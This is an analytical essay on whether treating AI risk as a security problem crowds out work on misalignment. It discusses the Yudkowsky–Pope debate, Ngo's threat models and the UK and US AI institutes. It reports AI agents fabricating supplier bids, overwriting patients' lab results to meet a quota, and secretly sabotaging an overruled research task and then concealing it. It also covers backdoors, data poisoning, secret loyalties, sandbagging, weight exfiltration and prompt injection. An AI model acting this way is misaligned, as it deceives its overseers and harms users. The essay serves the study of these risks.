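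He divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, "ordinary paranoia", consists of imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer with this skill worries that someone will steal the password file, so he encrypts it and hides the key, and perhaps encrypts the key as well. A programmer with the deeper skill dislikes having to assume that the thief will fail. She stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but can't turn back into the password. A thief who reads the whole file then gets nothing that the system will accept.

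Yudkowsky applied this to AI in a discussion of how to stop a system from improving itself too far overnight while nobody was watching. The person he was talking with thought such rapid improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess. He said the system should suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond.

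Arbital argues that designers need a suspicion similar to that of computer security to build an AI that turns out well, though it accepts that the right mindset isn't quite the same, since such an AI is not an adversary. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal from them. This wouldn't be a malfunction, because AIXI is designed only to maximise reward.

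### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole, but a language model works almost as well after two neighbouring layers are swapped. Developers can also double the size of a model or its training data without redesigning anything else, and larger models tend to be more robust.

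A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objected to these analogies, saying that researchers' changes to neural networks aren't really random and that rockets probably have plenty of interchangeable parts too. Even if Pope is right about the engineering, a model that tolerates a lot of rearranging could still have the wrong aims, and those aims might be harder to correct.

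Pope's better argument is that nobody is trying to make training fail. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will study it. But Pope regards a training technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time as very close to a full solution, because no attacker in the training process will learn to defeat it. He also says the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children.

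The success rate would stay at 99%, an important difference from security. Whether that is enough depends on how often developers use the technique and how bad one failure would be. If companies trained 300 powerful models this way, they should expect about three to have bad values, and might not know which ones.

Pope accepts that adversaries appear later, since users attack finished chatbots all the time and a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he argues that an AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the research meant to prevent it. He wants training methods that never produce a hostile AI, and says that Yudkowsky wants the same but expects it to be much harder.

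*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a later reply, argues that the missing adversary can be found in training itself. If a developer's plan rests on a false assumption, an AI that learns better than the developer may discover that the assumption is false, while the developer needs it to behave as though the assumption were true. The developer would then be safer with a less capable AI, which the reply treats as a sign of an adversarial situation. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* gives an example in which the developer deletes a dangerous subject from the training data, and a clever enough model uses the remaining data to work out what was deleted.

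Nothing in that example wants the developer to fail, so "adversarial" has a weaker meaning here than in security. But the advice is much the same, that developers shouldn't rely on the model failing to notice something.

The problem is easier to see when one AI judges another. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* considers an AI that produces plans and an evaluator that picks the best. If the evaluator has a weakness, a wide enough search will find a bad plan that it rates highly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that all current machine learning systems are vulnerable to attack and that this creates serious problems for existing alignment proposals. If so, developers should expect AI evaluators to have such weaknesses.

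To win the argument, Yudkowsky's side would have to show that models, or the process that trains them, find and use gaps in safeguards without an outsider pushing them, and do so often enough for rare flaws to matter. Pope's side would have to show that training gives models good enough aims to keep their remaining errors rare and scattered, even as they become more capable.

There is more evidence now than in 2023, when Pope could reasonably write that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) cites research in which AIs under pressure used tools they had been explicitly told not to use. In the British institute's test, Mythos rewrote files to make them look harmless, which is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a model avoids breaking its own rules. These results favour Yudkowsky's side somewhat, at least about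 finished models. They are weaker evidence about training, and neither shows how often such things happen in ordinary use.

### Containing a model and understanding it

Even if misalignment is enough like a security problem, security researchers may not know how to solve it. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini presents the field's history to alignment researchers as a warning. He says that researchers wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years on stopping attackers from fooling programs that label pictures, and made very little progress, although finding the faults was easy (quoted in Willison, 2024).

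Containing a model is more practical because a security team can do it without knowing why the model misbehaves, though this doesn't change the model's disposition. The reason is sometimes obvious, as it probably would be in an example from Qi and colleagues, where a robot meets its goal of an environment free of messes by disabling its own vision so that it won't find any.

A large language model's behavior is harder to explain. Suppose a coding model deletes a test that its program keeps failing. It may have misread its instructions, it may have learned in training that a program with no failing tests earns a reward, or it may be hiding a fault from its user. If the company takes away the model's permission to delete files, the deletions will stop in all three cases. But clearer instructions would fix only the first, and the company wouldn't know whether to rewrite the instructions, change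 the training or stop trusting the model altogether.

Yudkowsky doesn't think containment is enough either. He writes that you should build an AI that never looks for ways to hurt you, rather than rely on clever defences to make sure it finds none. To do that, a developer would have to know what makes a model start looking, and a security team can contain a model for years without finding out. The software-security veteran who wanted champions in every team seems to agree that this is different work from security. In *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, the veteran calls alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways", and can imagine people solving it before they make software secure.

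## The argument that misuse and misalignment should not be separated

Critics and defenders of the security framing both treat misuse and misalignment as separate problems, and disagree about whether work on one detracts from work on the other. In October 2024 Richard Ngo proposed that people stop separating them, in a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. The talk drew on research he had done at OpenAI, and he offered it as a provocation. He said the other speakers at the event disagreed about whether there were three or four kinds of AI risk, but all counted misuse and misalignment among them.

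### Ngo's argument

Ngo begins with the shift from AI tools to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Someone who misuses a chatbot has to ask for harmful text and then act on it, while someone who misuses an agent can give it a goal and leave it to work. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and copies the patient records. A criminal may have told it to, or it may have decided that the records would help with some innocent task. In both cases it would look for a weak password, copy the files and perhaps delete the logs. The cases differ only in what prompted the attack, and Ngo doubts that this is the best way to sort threats.

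Ngo argues that a company trying hard to prevent misuse would also do much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. It would monitor what users ask its models to do, and it could use most of the same equipment to monitor what the models do unasked. It would also look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model and can switch on with a chosen input. This is much like looking for a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well until it turns to aims of its own, because both involve searching for inputs that radically change the model's behaviour. Ngo even compares jailbreaking, where a person words a request to get past a model's safeguards, with AIs passing each other hidden messages, since in both cases an input leads a model to do something bad.

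These comparisons work better for detecting trouble than for preventing it. If a model has a backdoor, engineers can search the training data for whatever the attacker planted, and lock the attacker out before they train the next model. Neither step helps if a model became deceptive through ordinary training, because there was no attacker.

The political half of the argument is that who the actor is matters more than whether the harm counts as misuse. Ngo points out that militaries have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, though people usually call bioweapons a misuse problem and imagine terrorists using a model that anyone can download. The terrorist scenario suggests restricting such models, but a state will have AI whether or not companies publish theirs, so restrictions might do little except deprive defenders of useful tools. The threat from misalignment varies just as much,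 since a misaligned model on a server in the Bahamas is very different from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces.

Ngo prefers to talk about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways". This could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. Outsiders may not know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, and Ngo thinks they usually don't need to. The concept should suit a security body, which could treat a rogue AI as one more hostile group.

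However, the definition covers only attempts to grab power. An agent that falsifies a report to meet a deadline is misaligned, but it isn't seeking power. A body that organised its work around misaligned coalitions could overlook that agent, which is roughly what critics of the security framing fear.

### An agent that commits fraud to meet a target

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 run a simulated vending machine business for a year against rival agents. The model finished with a record average balance of $11,182. In doing so, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

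It is hard to say what the user intended here. Andon Labs had told earlier models in the simulation to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. A manager who said that to an employee wouldn't be asking for fraud, but he would deserve some of the blame if the employee committed it. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* similarly argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Calling the resulting AI catastrophe "misuse" makes these people sound like supervillains, while calling it an "accident" makes the harm sound unpredictable when they had failed to take an obvious risk seriously.

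In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested how much depends on the user's instructions by giving agents 40 simulated jobs in two versions. One version ordered the agent to achieve a result, and the other only said that a lot depended on the result. In one job, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in its database qualified. Its standing instructions said to recruit only patients who genuinely met the medical criteria. The agent decided that the other 25 patients' lab results were probably "data entry errors" and overwrote them with qualifying numbers.

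Across the 12 models tested, both versions ran properly in 473 pairs. Agents deliberately broke the rules in 159 of these pairs when ordered to achieve the result, and in 139 without the order. So removing the order prevented only about an eighth of the violations.

The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, while xAI's Grok 4.20 broke them in 63% of its runs. Both models had the same instructions, so the user can't explain the difference. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since Grok rated 46 of its 49 bad runs as unethical when later asked to judge its own conduct.

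The main remedy is therefore training. Li and colleagues want developers to train agents on cases where the rules conflict with the target, so that the agents treat the rules as limits on which plans they may consider. They didn't test whether this would work. Their scenarios were artificial and their judges were other AI models, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often agents cheat in real jobs. Nobody in the clinical trial intended fraud, so there was no attacker to stop, but a careful user could also help by not letting a recruiting agent edit lab results.

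### A model trained to serve one faction

Suppose an engineer at an AI company secretly trains its model to favour a political faction, and government ministries then use the model to write briefings. The model leaves out facts that would embarrass the faction, without further instructions from the engineer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this a sophisticated secret loyalty. They think current models lack the awareness and intelligence to scheme for somebody in this way, but that models may soon be able to.

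The engineer intends the harm, so he is misusing the model. But neither the ministries nor the rest of the company intended it, so for them the model is misaligned. If the head of the company ordered the engineer to do it, the model is arguably doing exactly what its developer wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats this as a question of which group a system is supposed to be aligned with, which could be its designers, its users or all of humanity. A model can be perfectly aligned with one group while working against the others.

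The company could stop the engineer beforehand by controlling who can change the training process and keeping records that nobody can alter. Once the model is in use, though, imprisoning him won't change the model's loyalty. Somebody has to discover what the model is doing, then retrain or withdraw it, as they would if it had picked up the same bias by accident.

This case fits Ngo's argument very well. *AI-enabled coups*, an essay about small groups using AI to seize power, notes that many defences against such coups would also help against an AI seizing power for itself. These include checking models for secret loyalties, monitoring them for suspicious behaviour and preventing insiders from tampering with training. The essay also gives a political reason to stress coups, since people unconvinced by the evidence for misalignment may still support slowing AI development to prevent a coup.

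### A model trained on poisoned data

In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the repositories to train its R1 model, and the text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of very different sizes, so an attacker may not need many more documents for a large model than for a small one.

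Pliny intended to create the weakness, but DeepSeek didn't. People who later used it may have wanted dangerous instructions, or only to see whether it worked. Lin and colleagues count data poisoning as a security problem, but the attack may also leave the model with a misaligned objective, which they classify as a safety problem.

As with the secretly loyal model, catching the attacker after training is too late. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers in 2028 poisoning an American company's coding agent so that it plants subtle bugs when it recognises American software. The company finds out nine months after releasing the agent. Arresting the officers then would not fix the agent or the code it had written, so the company would have to replace the agent and its customers would have to replace nine months of code.

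Banerjee and Aarne propose four defences, and only some of them depend on an attacker being involved. Securing the company's computers keeps intruders out, and auditing the data can reveal documents they planted. Neither would do much about a model that learned bad habits from a badly chosen reward. But examining the finished model could reveal its bad habits wherever they came from. Monitoring the model in use could also reveal them, and the company could block harmful actions.

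The attacker could also be an AI. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents among the possible attackers, along with nation-states, insiders and terrorists. If a misaligned model helped prepare the training data for its successor, it could poison the data without any human wanting it to. Restricting the model's access to the data would then be both ordinary security work and a defence against misalignment.

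### Removing every malicious user

Lin and colleagues think the division still helps people decide what to do, because safety and security need different "toolboxes". They compare an AI system that has only security to a heavily fortified building with faulty wiring that better locks won't repair.

If a company excluded every malicious person, including customers, employees and hackers, nobody would plant a backdoor or train the model to serve a faction. But the clinical-trial agent would still have only 30 eligible patients and a quota of 50, and its training would be the same, so the misalignment would remain.

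*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case that also involves no malicious person. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company where the team wanted to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. After the project leader overruled its objection, Gemini replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so that the job appeared to run normally but removed nothing. It reported success and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

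These numbers don't measure how often a model would sabotage a real project, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for scenarios that produced failures, and Gemini wrote in 12 of the runs that it might be in a test. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly. Still, perfect staff vetting would not have made a company any safer from the interference that did occur.

Ngo could accept all this, since he says only that *most* technical and governance work can ignore who is in charge. A monitor that checked what Gemini did to the training files might have caught it, just as it would have caught a human saboteur. But the monitor would have to watch the agent's own actions, because a company that screened only its staff's requests would find nothing wrong.

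Treating misuse and misalignment as one problem is riskier when a remedy for one makes the other worse. Lynch and colleagues also simulated a founder, Marcus, who was closing his startup and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted a reply to an investor that left out the payment, then deleted the record of it when Marcus asked it to. In another, it disclosed his records to a lawyer and, after he told it to stop, warned the investors while he was away. Lynch and colleagues call the cover-up harmful compliance and the unauthorised disclosure agentic misalignment. Training the model to obey users more strictly would probably prevent the disclosure, but would also make the cover-up more likely.

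*Misalignment or misuse?* warns about this conflict. The paper notes that the inventors of constitutional AI, a method of training a model on feedback from another model, admitted that their technique makes it easier to train "pernicious systems" as well as good ones. It also argues that the conflict isn't inevitable, since a system aligned with the interests of everyone affected would refuse to serve a dictator. But a developer who doesn't distinguish misuse from misalignment may never notice that it has to aim for that kind of alignment.

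### What the mixed cases mean for crowding out

Where misuse and misalignment cannot be separated, crowding out is partly a matter of how research is labelled. Suppose an institute has 40 people studying misalignment and counts its backdoor researchers as security staff. If it moves ten people from misalignment to backdoors, it will record a loss of a quarter of its misalignment staff. But if those ten work on detecting hidden behaviour in models, much of what they discover may also apply to deceptive models that nobody has tampered with.

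It would matter more if those ten people had been studying agents like the one in the clinical trial. That agent had no backdoor, and its user wanted patients who were actually eligible. A security body could secure the agent's training data, block every jailbreak and vet every customer without learning why the agent falsified the lab results. To find out whether concern about misalignment is being crowded out, one would therefore have to check whether anyone still studies uncompromised models doing ordinary work for honest users.

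## Did the UK institute's work on misalignment shrink after its renaming?

The published work on misalignment from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown since the renaming in February 2025. Its researchers still study how models behave when no attacker has interfered with them. In November 2025 AISI reported on tests of three of Anthropic's Claude models for misalignment, and in April 2026 on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Its grants to outside researchers also grew, until the institute postponed a second round that ministers had promised for the summer of 2026. It is much harder to tell whether the share of staff working on misalignment rose or fell, because the public figures don't show how many people work on each subject.

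### The announcement and the letter

The UK Government didn't mention misalignment or loss of control in its press release of 14 February 2025. It gave four examples of crimes and weapons, and promised that the institute's work "won't change". It also promised research on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", which could include loss of control.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, sent a parliamentary committee a letter that mostly repeated the press release. Near the end, he warned about risks "from the models themselves" and added that the government must not ignore them. In a statement to Parliament that the UK Government issued the same day, he said the institute would be "critical to this mission".

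Misalignment was back in the official description within ten days, though not by name. It still got less attention than crime. Criminal misuse had a new team, a partnership with the Home Office and a first project, on AI-made images of child abuse, while risks from the models themselves had a paragraph, and Kyle presented them as a future concern. If these documents were the only evidence, critics could fairly conclude that misalignment had become a lower priority.

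Officials also gave different accounts of whether anything had changed. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025).

Kyle's account leaves out some of the institute's earlier work. In August 2024, six months before the renaming, AISI announced projects on safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. The projects were to focus on loss of control and autonomy, neither of which is among the four harms he listed. Later official descriptions covered these subjects. In October 2025 a minister answering for the UK Government in the House of Lords named four of the institute's subjects, including "risks from autonomous systems".

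### Three teams and six domains

On 11 March 2025, 25 days after the renaming, the AI Security Institute described a Safeguards Analysis team that worked against misuse and two teams, Control and Alignment, that worked against loss of control. It was hiring for all three.

Control researchers assume that a model may be trying to get round the people overseeing it, and test whether those people would stop it. They have another AI play a misaligned model in a realistic setting, such as a copy of an AI company's code, and see what it can do without being caught or stopped. Alignment researchers try to build a model that wouldn't try to get round its overseers.

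The institute's reason for not leaving all this work to the misuse team was that safeguards against misuse "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". For example, a filter that blocks anthrax recipes won't detect a coding model quietly weakening the software it was asked to repair. The institute also expected control to become unreliable once models were too capable for human auditors to keep up with, so it funded alignment research as well.

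AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six kinds of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning science that could help to make weapons as well as medicines
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience, which covers disruption from the wide use of AI
- human influence, which covers manipulation and persuasion

The first three risks mainly concern misuse, and misalignment falls mostly under the risk from autonomous systems. The institute defines that risk as misuse "escalating out of control", or systems "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight". Only the second half of the definition clearly covers a model that nobody has compromised and whose user is honest, but the detailed plans are mostly about such models. The team wanted to know whether models could subvert the measures meant to control them, and how likely they were to try.

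Misalignment is one of the agenda's six domains, but Control and Alignment are two of the three teams in its section on solutions. A critic could cite the first count and a defender the second, but neither shows how many people were in each team.

### Methods from nuclear power and aviation

AISI's autonomous systems team took two of its methods from industries that mainly guard against accidents, although critics of the security framing worry that a security body will address misalignment with methods designed to stop attackers.

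Neither fault tree analysis nor system-theoretic process analysis requires an attacker. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. To copy itself to a server abroad, for example, a model would need access to its own weights (the numbers produced by training), a connection to the outside world, and a monitor that failed to detect the copying. The engineers can then see which failure would be easiest to rule out. In system-theoretic process analysis, they look at who controls what, and at how a controller could give a harmful command, or fail to give a necessary one, even when every part is working properly.

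The team then broke each dangerous ability into smaller skills and built a test for each. It had 50 tasks to measure whether a model could replicate itself across the internet. In one, the model had to do a legitimate job while smuggling out a set of weights without another AI noticing.

A particular focus of the agenda is sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do or how it would behave. The team planned to study models that hold back when they detect a test, models that wait until the date suggests testing is over, and models that misbehave so rarely that testers miss it. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a thousand tests have less than a one-in-ten chance of catching it.

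Most of the tests the team had already built measured capability. Tests of disposition were still a plan in May 2025, when the team said it expected to study how inclined models were to preserve themselves, subvert controls or attempt catastrophic harm. AISI published the Claude tests six months later, though it could have dropped the plan unnoticed if it had been losing interest in misalignment. In April 2026 it published the sabotage tests and research on why models sometimes act against their users' intentions.

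### The alignment team's agenda

AISI's alignment team published its own agenda the day after the main one appeared. It addressed AI systems that pursue harmful courses of action on their own, outside human control. The team thought no known technical remedy would be reliable once AI passed artificial general intelligence, roughly the point where it can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

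The team decided to start with honesty. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm. A deceptive system could hide the evidence that its overseers need. Honesty is also easier to define precisely than most other parts of alignment, and researchers can sometimes check it.

Its method is to write out the argument that a proposed technique would make a model safe, look for the gaps, and pay outside experts to fill them. The team did this first for debate, in which developers train a model on a game that it should win by giving honest and accurate answers. A developer who relied on debate would have to show that:

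1. training had taught the model to play the game well;
2. the game really rewarded correct answers;
3. the model would behave much the same after its release;
4. correct answers most of the time would be good enough.

The team acknowledged that in some versions of the debate game, a dishonest player can quickly construct an argument whose flaw an honest player would need an impractically long time to find. Until somebody solves this, debate may not reward correct answers.

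The last claim also has a problem, because even if the other difficulties can be overcome, the theory usually guarantees only a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. With an ε of 0.001, the model would be wrong about once in a thousand answers. Learning theory treats those errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose which answers to get wrong. It could answer 999 routine questions correctly and lie about whether it had disabled its monitor. Pope's training technique that works 99% of the time would be far less reassuring if the model could choose the 1% of cases where it fails.

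This work has little to do with fraud or chemical weapons. If the institute had narrowed its focus to the harms in the press release, it would hardly have published this work less than three months later.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also pays for alignment research elsewhere. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (30 July 2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million. By February 2026, the fund had grown to over £27 million, with grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

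The Alignment Project was also much larger than the institute's previous fund. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a £5 million programme, with grants of up to £200,000, that the government presented mainly in terms of misuse and national security. The Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million and attracted people from outside the usual field. One grant AISI describes went to a group including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and are applying this to the control of AI.

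However, much of the money came from outside funders. OpenAI promised $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which was roughly a fifth of the whole fund and nearly half of its £12 million increase. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charitable funders also contributed, as did public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The UK government didn't give a figure for the institute's own contribution, so the whole increase could have come from outside funders, without any more money from ministers.

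Who paid may not matter much for the amount of research done, provided the companies wouldn't have funded the same work anyway. OpenAI chose the fund partly because the institute already had a selection process and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI said its grant didn't influence the selection and only let the institute fund more of the projects it had already vetted. The institute probably brought in some money for independent alignment research that would otherwise have stayed inside companies, but the fund's total is a poor measure of how much the British government cares about misalignment.

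### Budget and staff

The institute as a whole has not lacked money since its renaming. The government pledged it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, Out-Law reported, and Mint's *AI oversight* put its annual budget at about £66 million.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to pay for testing, research and technical standards. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber vulnerabilities. The Treasury described the institute's money in terms of AI capabilities and risks, without singling out alignment or loss of control, so the institute can spend some of it on misalignment but doesn't have to.

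Some money for dealing with misaligned models will now go to another body. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". Looking only at the institute's budget would miss this money. But a unit that responds to incidents may concentrate on containing an agent and do little to find out why it went wrong.

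There is less information about staff. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. In the year to March 2026 it had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT, the science department that then ran it. Some of that growth must have come before the renaming, and neither figure is broken down by team.

The totals make a fall in the number of people working on misalignment unlikely. If nine of the 30 researchers worked on it in 2024, misalignment's share of the technical staff would have had to drop from 30% to below 9% for the number to have fallen by 2026. So small a group probably could not run control and alignment research, test new models for misalignment and help to manage 60 grants. But the share could easily have slipped from 30% to 20% without anyone outside the institute knowing.

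The most important known departure is Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons, and that he would start a nonprofit for alignment research and keep advising the institute. When he arrived, he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, but by the end he spent 20% on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risks.

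Irving wrote that friction with government had in many ways decreased, and he urged senior researchers to apply for his job. He would have been among the first to notice if the security framing had displaced alignment work. His comments aren't conclusive, because people are often polite about an employer they have just left, particularly one they still advise. But he had little reason to recommend the post to other alignment researchers if he thought the institute was scaling back that work.

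### Counting publications

By late October 2026, AISI's website listed 97 posts, going back to February 2024. Based on its title and one-line summary, a post counts as work on misalignment if it concerns a model acting against the wishes of its developers or users, or ways to prevent, detect or contain this. A post counts as work on attacks and misuse if it mainly concerns criminal or hostile use, attacks on models, safeguards against either, or models' skill in hacking or biology. Some posts have no date, but the list runs from newest to oldest, so their position shows which period they belong to.

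| Period | All posts | On misalignment | On attacks and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to 13 February 2025 | 25 | 1 (4%) | 3 (12%) |
| 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026 | 33 | 7 (21%) | 8 (24%) |
| 14 February to 26 October 2026 | 39 | 9 (23%) | 14 (36%) |

The post of March 2025 about the three teams covers both subjects, so it counts in both columns.

Posts on misalignment increased in number and as a share of the total, and so did posts on attacks and misuse. Neither subject seems to have grown at the other's expense, because most of the posts from 2024 were about neither. They covered the institute's progress, partnerships, general testing tools and calls for applications, as one would expect from a new organisation.

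In 2026 posts on attacks and misuse came to outnumber those on misalignment, but the size of the gap depends on how borderline posts are classified. Counting four such posts as misalignment would raise its total from 9 to 13. They concern agents escaping from a test environment, an agent working out who was testing it, models that flatter their users, and models that may not admit to being AI. Two of the original nine are about the institute's own incident in July 2026, which it would have had to explain whatever its priorities were.

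A count of posts is a crude measure because one post may announce a partnership while another describes a year of experiments. The list also omits the July 2025 announcement of the Alignment Project. Some of the joint tests of new models in 2024 may have covered autonomous behaviour that their summaries don't mention.

Secrecy probably distorts the comparison more than any of this. AISI said in its research agenda that it couldn't publish the full scope of its work because some was sensitive, and it gave no details of its research on dual-use science. Work on weapons is more likely to stay secret than work on the theory of debate, so misalignment probably makes up a smaller share of the institute's research than of the posts.

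AISI kept writing safety cases after it stopped filing posts under that heading. The last post filed under "Safety Cases" dates from 10 February 2025, four days before the renaming. Irving's team had split into several teams, and both Control and Alignment continued the work. Posts filed under "Control" begin that April.

Beaumont's review of 2025 gives some idea of what the institute's leaders wanted to be known for. None of his ten headings mentions alignment or loss of control, but none mentions weapons or crime either. In one heading, he celebrates finding "critical vulnerabilities". He addresses misalignment further down, where he discusses tests for self-replication and sandbagging and a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

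### Other explanations for the growth

The institute may have done more work on misalignment because of the new name, despite it, or for unrelated reasons.

Many of the people who did the work had joined before the renaming. Irving officially started in April 2024, and his safety case team was planning research on loss of control by that August. The institute could hardly have designed its control and alignment teams in the 25 days between the renaming and the post describing them. A paper on control measures that it published in April 2025 must also have been well under way when the name changed. This supports Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change, but it means the first year is weak evidence of the security framing's effects. The framing would probably take effect slowly, through whom the institute hires and which projects it starts. The choice of Irving's successor may be better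 evidence than anything published in 2025.

Models were also becoming more capable. AISI reported in December 2025 that they could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. A model that can work alone for an hour has more chances to do something its user didn't want. In July 2026 AISI found cheating in every one of its tests of cyber capability. These were security tests, meant to measure hacking skills, but they produced evidence about the models' dispositions.

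This suggests that security work can draw attention to misalignment, contrary to what critics expect. But it also means that an institute with a fixed number of staff could publish more about misalignment every year simply because models were misbehaving more, even if the problem were growing faster than the effort to solve it.

Concern about such behaviour may now also be bringing in funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic as background to the extra £120 million. The institute might have received the same increase if it had kept "safety" in its name.

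### The second round of grants

The clearest evidence of a reduction comes from the Alignment Project. When the UK government announced the first grants in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect it. By mid-August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

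AISI gave no reason there, but several are plausible. It had awarded over £27 million in the first round, so it may have had nothing left to give until its partners contributed more. It had also moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded DSIT that July. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* quoted a peer, Lionel Tarassenko, who warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". The institute was also dealing with its own incident, and its chief scientist was leaving or about to leave.

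Outsiders have had trouble getting answers from the institute on other subjects. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), which was looking into AI and jobs, complained to the institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a meeting request for almost two months.

Whether the delay is evidence of crowding out depends on the reason for it. If the institute had simply spent the money, researchers face an ordinary gap between grants. If officials decided that alignment research had too little to do with security, this would be the kind of crowding out that critics predicted, even though the first round grew.

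## Do mandates and laws written in security terms still cover misalignment?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a mandate that covers security and competition but doesn't mention misalignment. But seven months after receiving it, CAISI asked the public about AI agents that "pursue misaligned objectives" and classed them as a security risk. Most respondents seem to have written about attackers instead. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers and a California law address misalignment more directly, by covering models that escape human control whether or not anyone has attacked them.

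### The American mandate

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced the centre's new name and tasks on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Most of the tasks he gave the centre concern national security. It was to write guidelines for making AI systems more secure, test models for dangerous capabilities, compare American AI with adversaries' AI, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

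The centre's tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The usual worry about all three is that a person will use AI to do harm. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, so a team that could demonstrate deception in a model could argue that deception belonged on the list. But the statement contained no instruction to look for it.

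The centre's only task that mentions covert behaviour was to check adversaries' AI systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". If a Chinese coding model quietly weakened the software it wrote for American customers, the centre would have clear instructions to investigate. But if an American model did the same because of a quirk in its training, staff would have to rely on a general sentence about finding threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

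The task of writing security guidelines is broader, because it covers AI systems in general and Lutnick didn't restrict it to demonstrable risks. Misalignment entered the centre's work through this task.

### How a misaligned model became a security risk

In January 2026 the centre published a request for information, a notice in which an agency asks for comments that may inform its guidance. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside the weaknesses that agents share with ordinary software and concentrates on risks that come from the AI model inside. It lists three sources of risk:

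- Attackers may feed a model hostile data, either while it is learning or while it is working. For example, someone could hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read.
- Somebody may have deliberately put a backdoor in the model.
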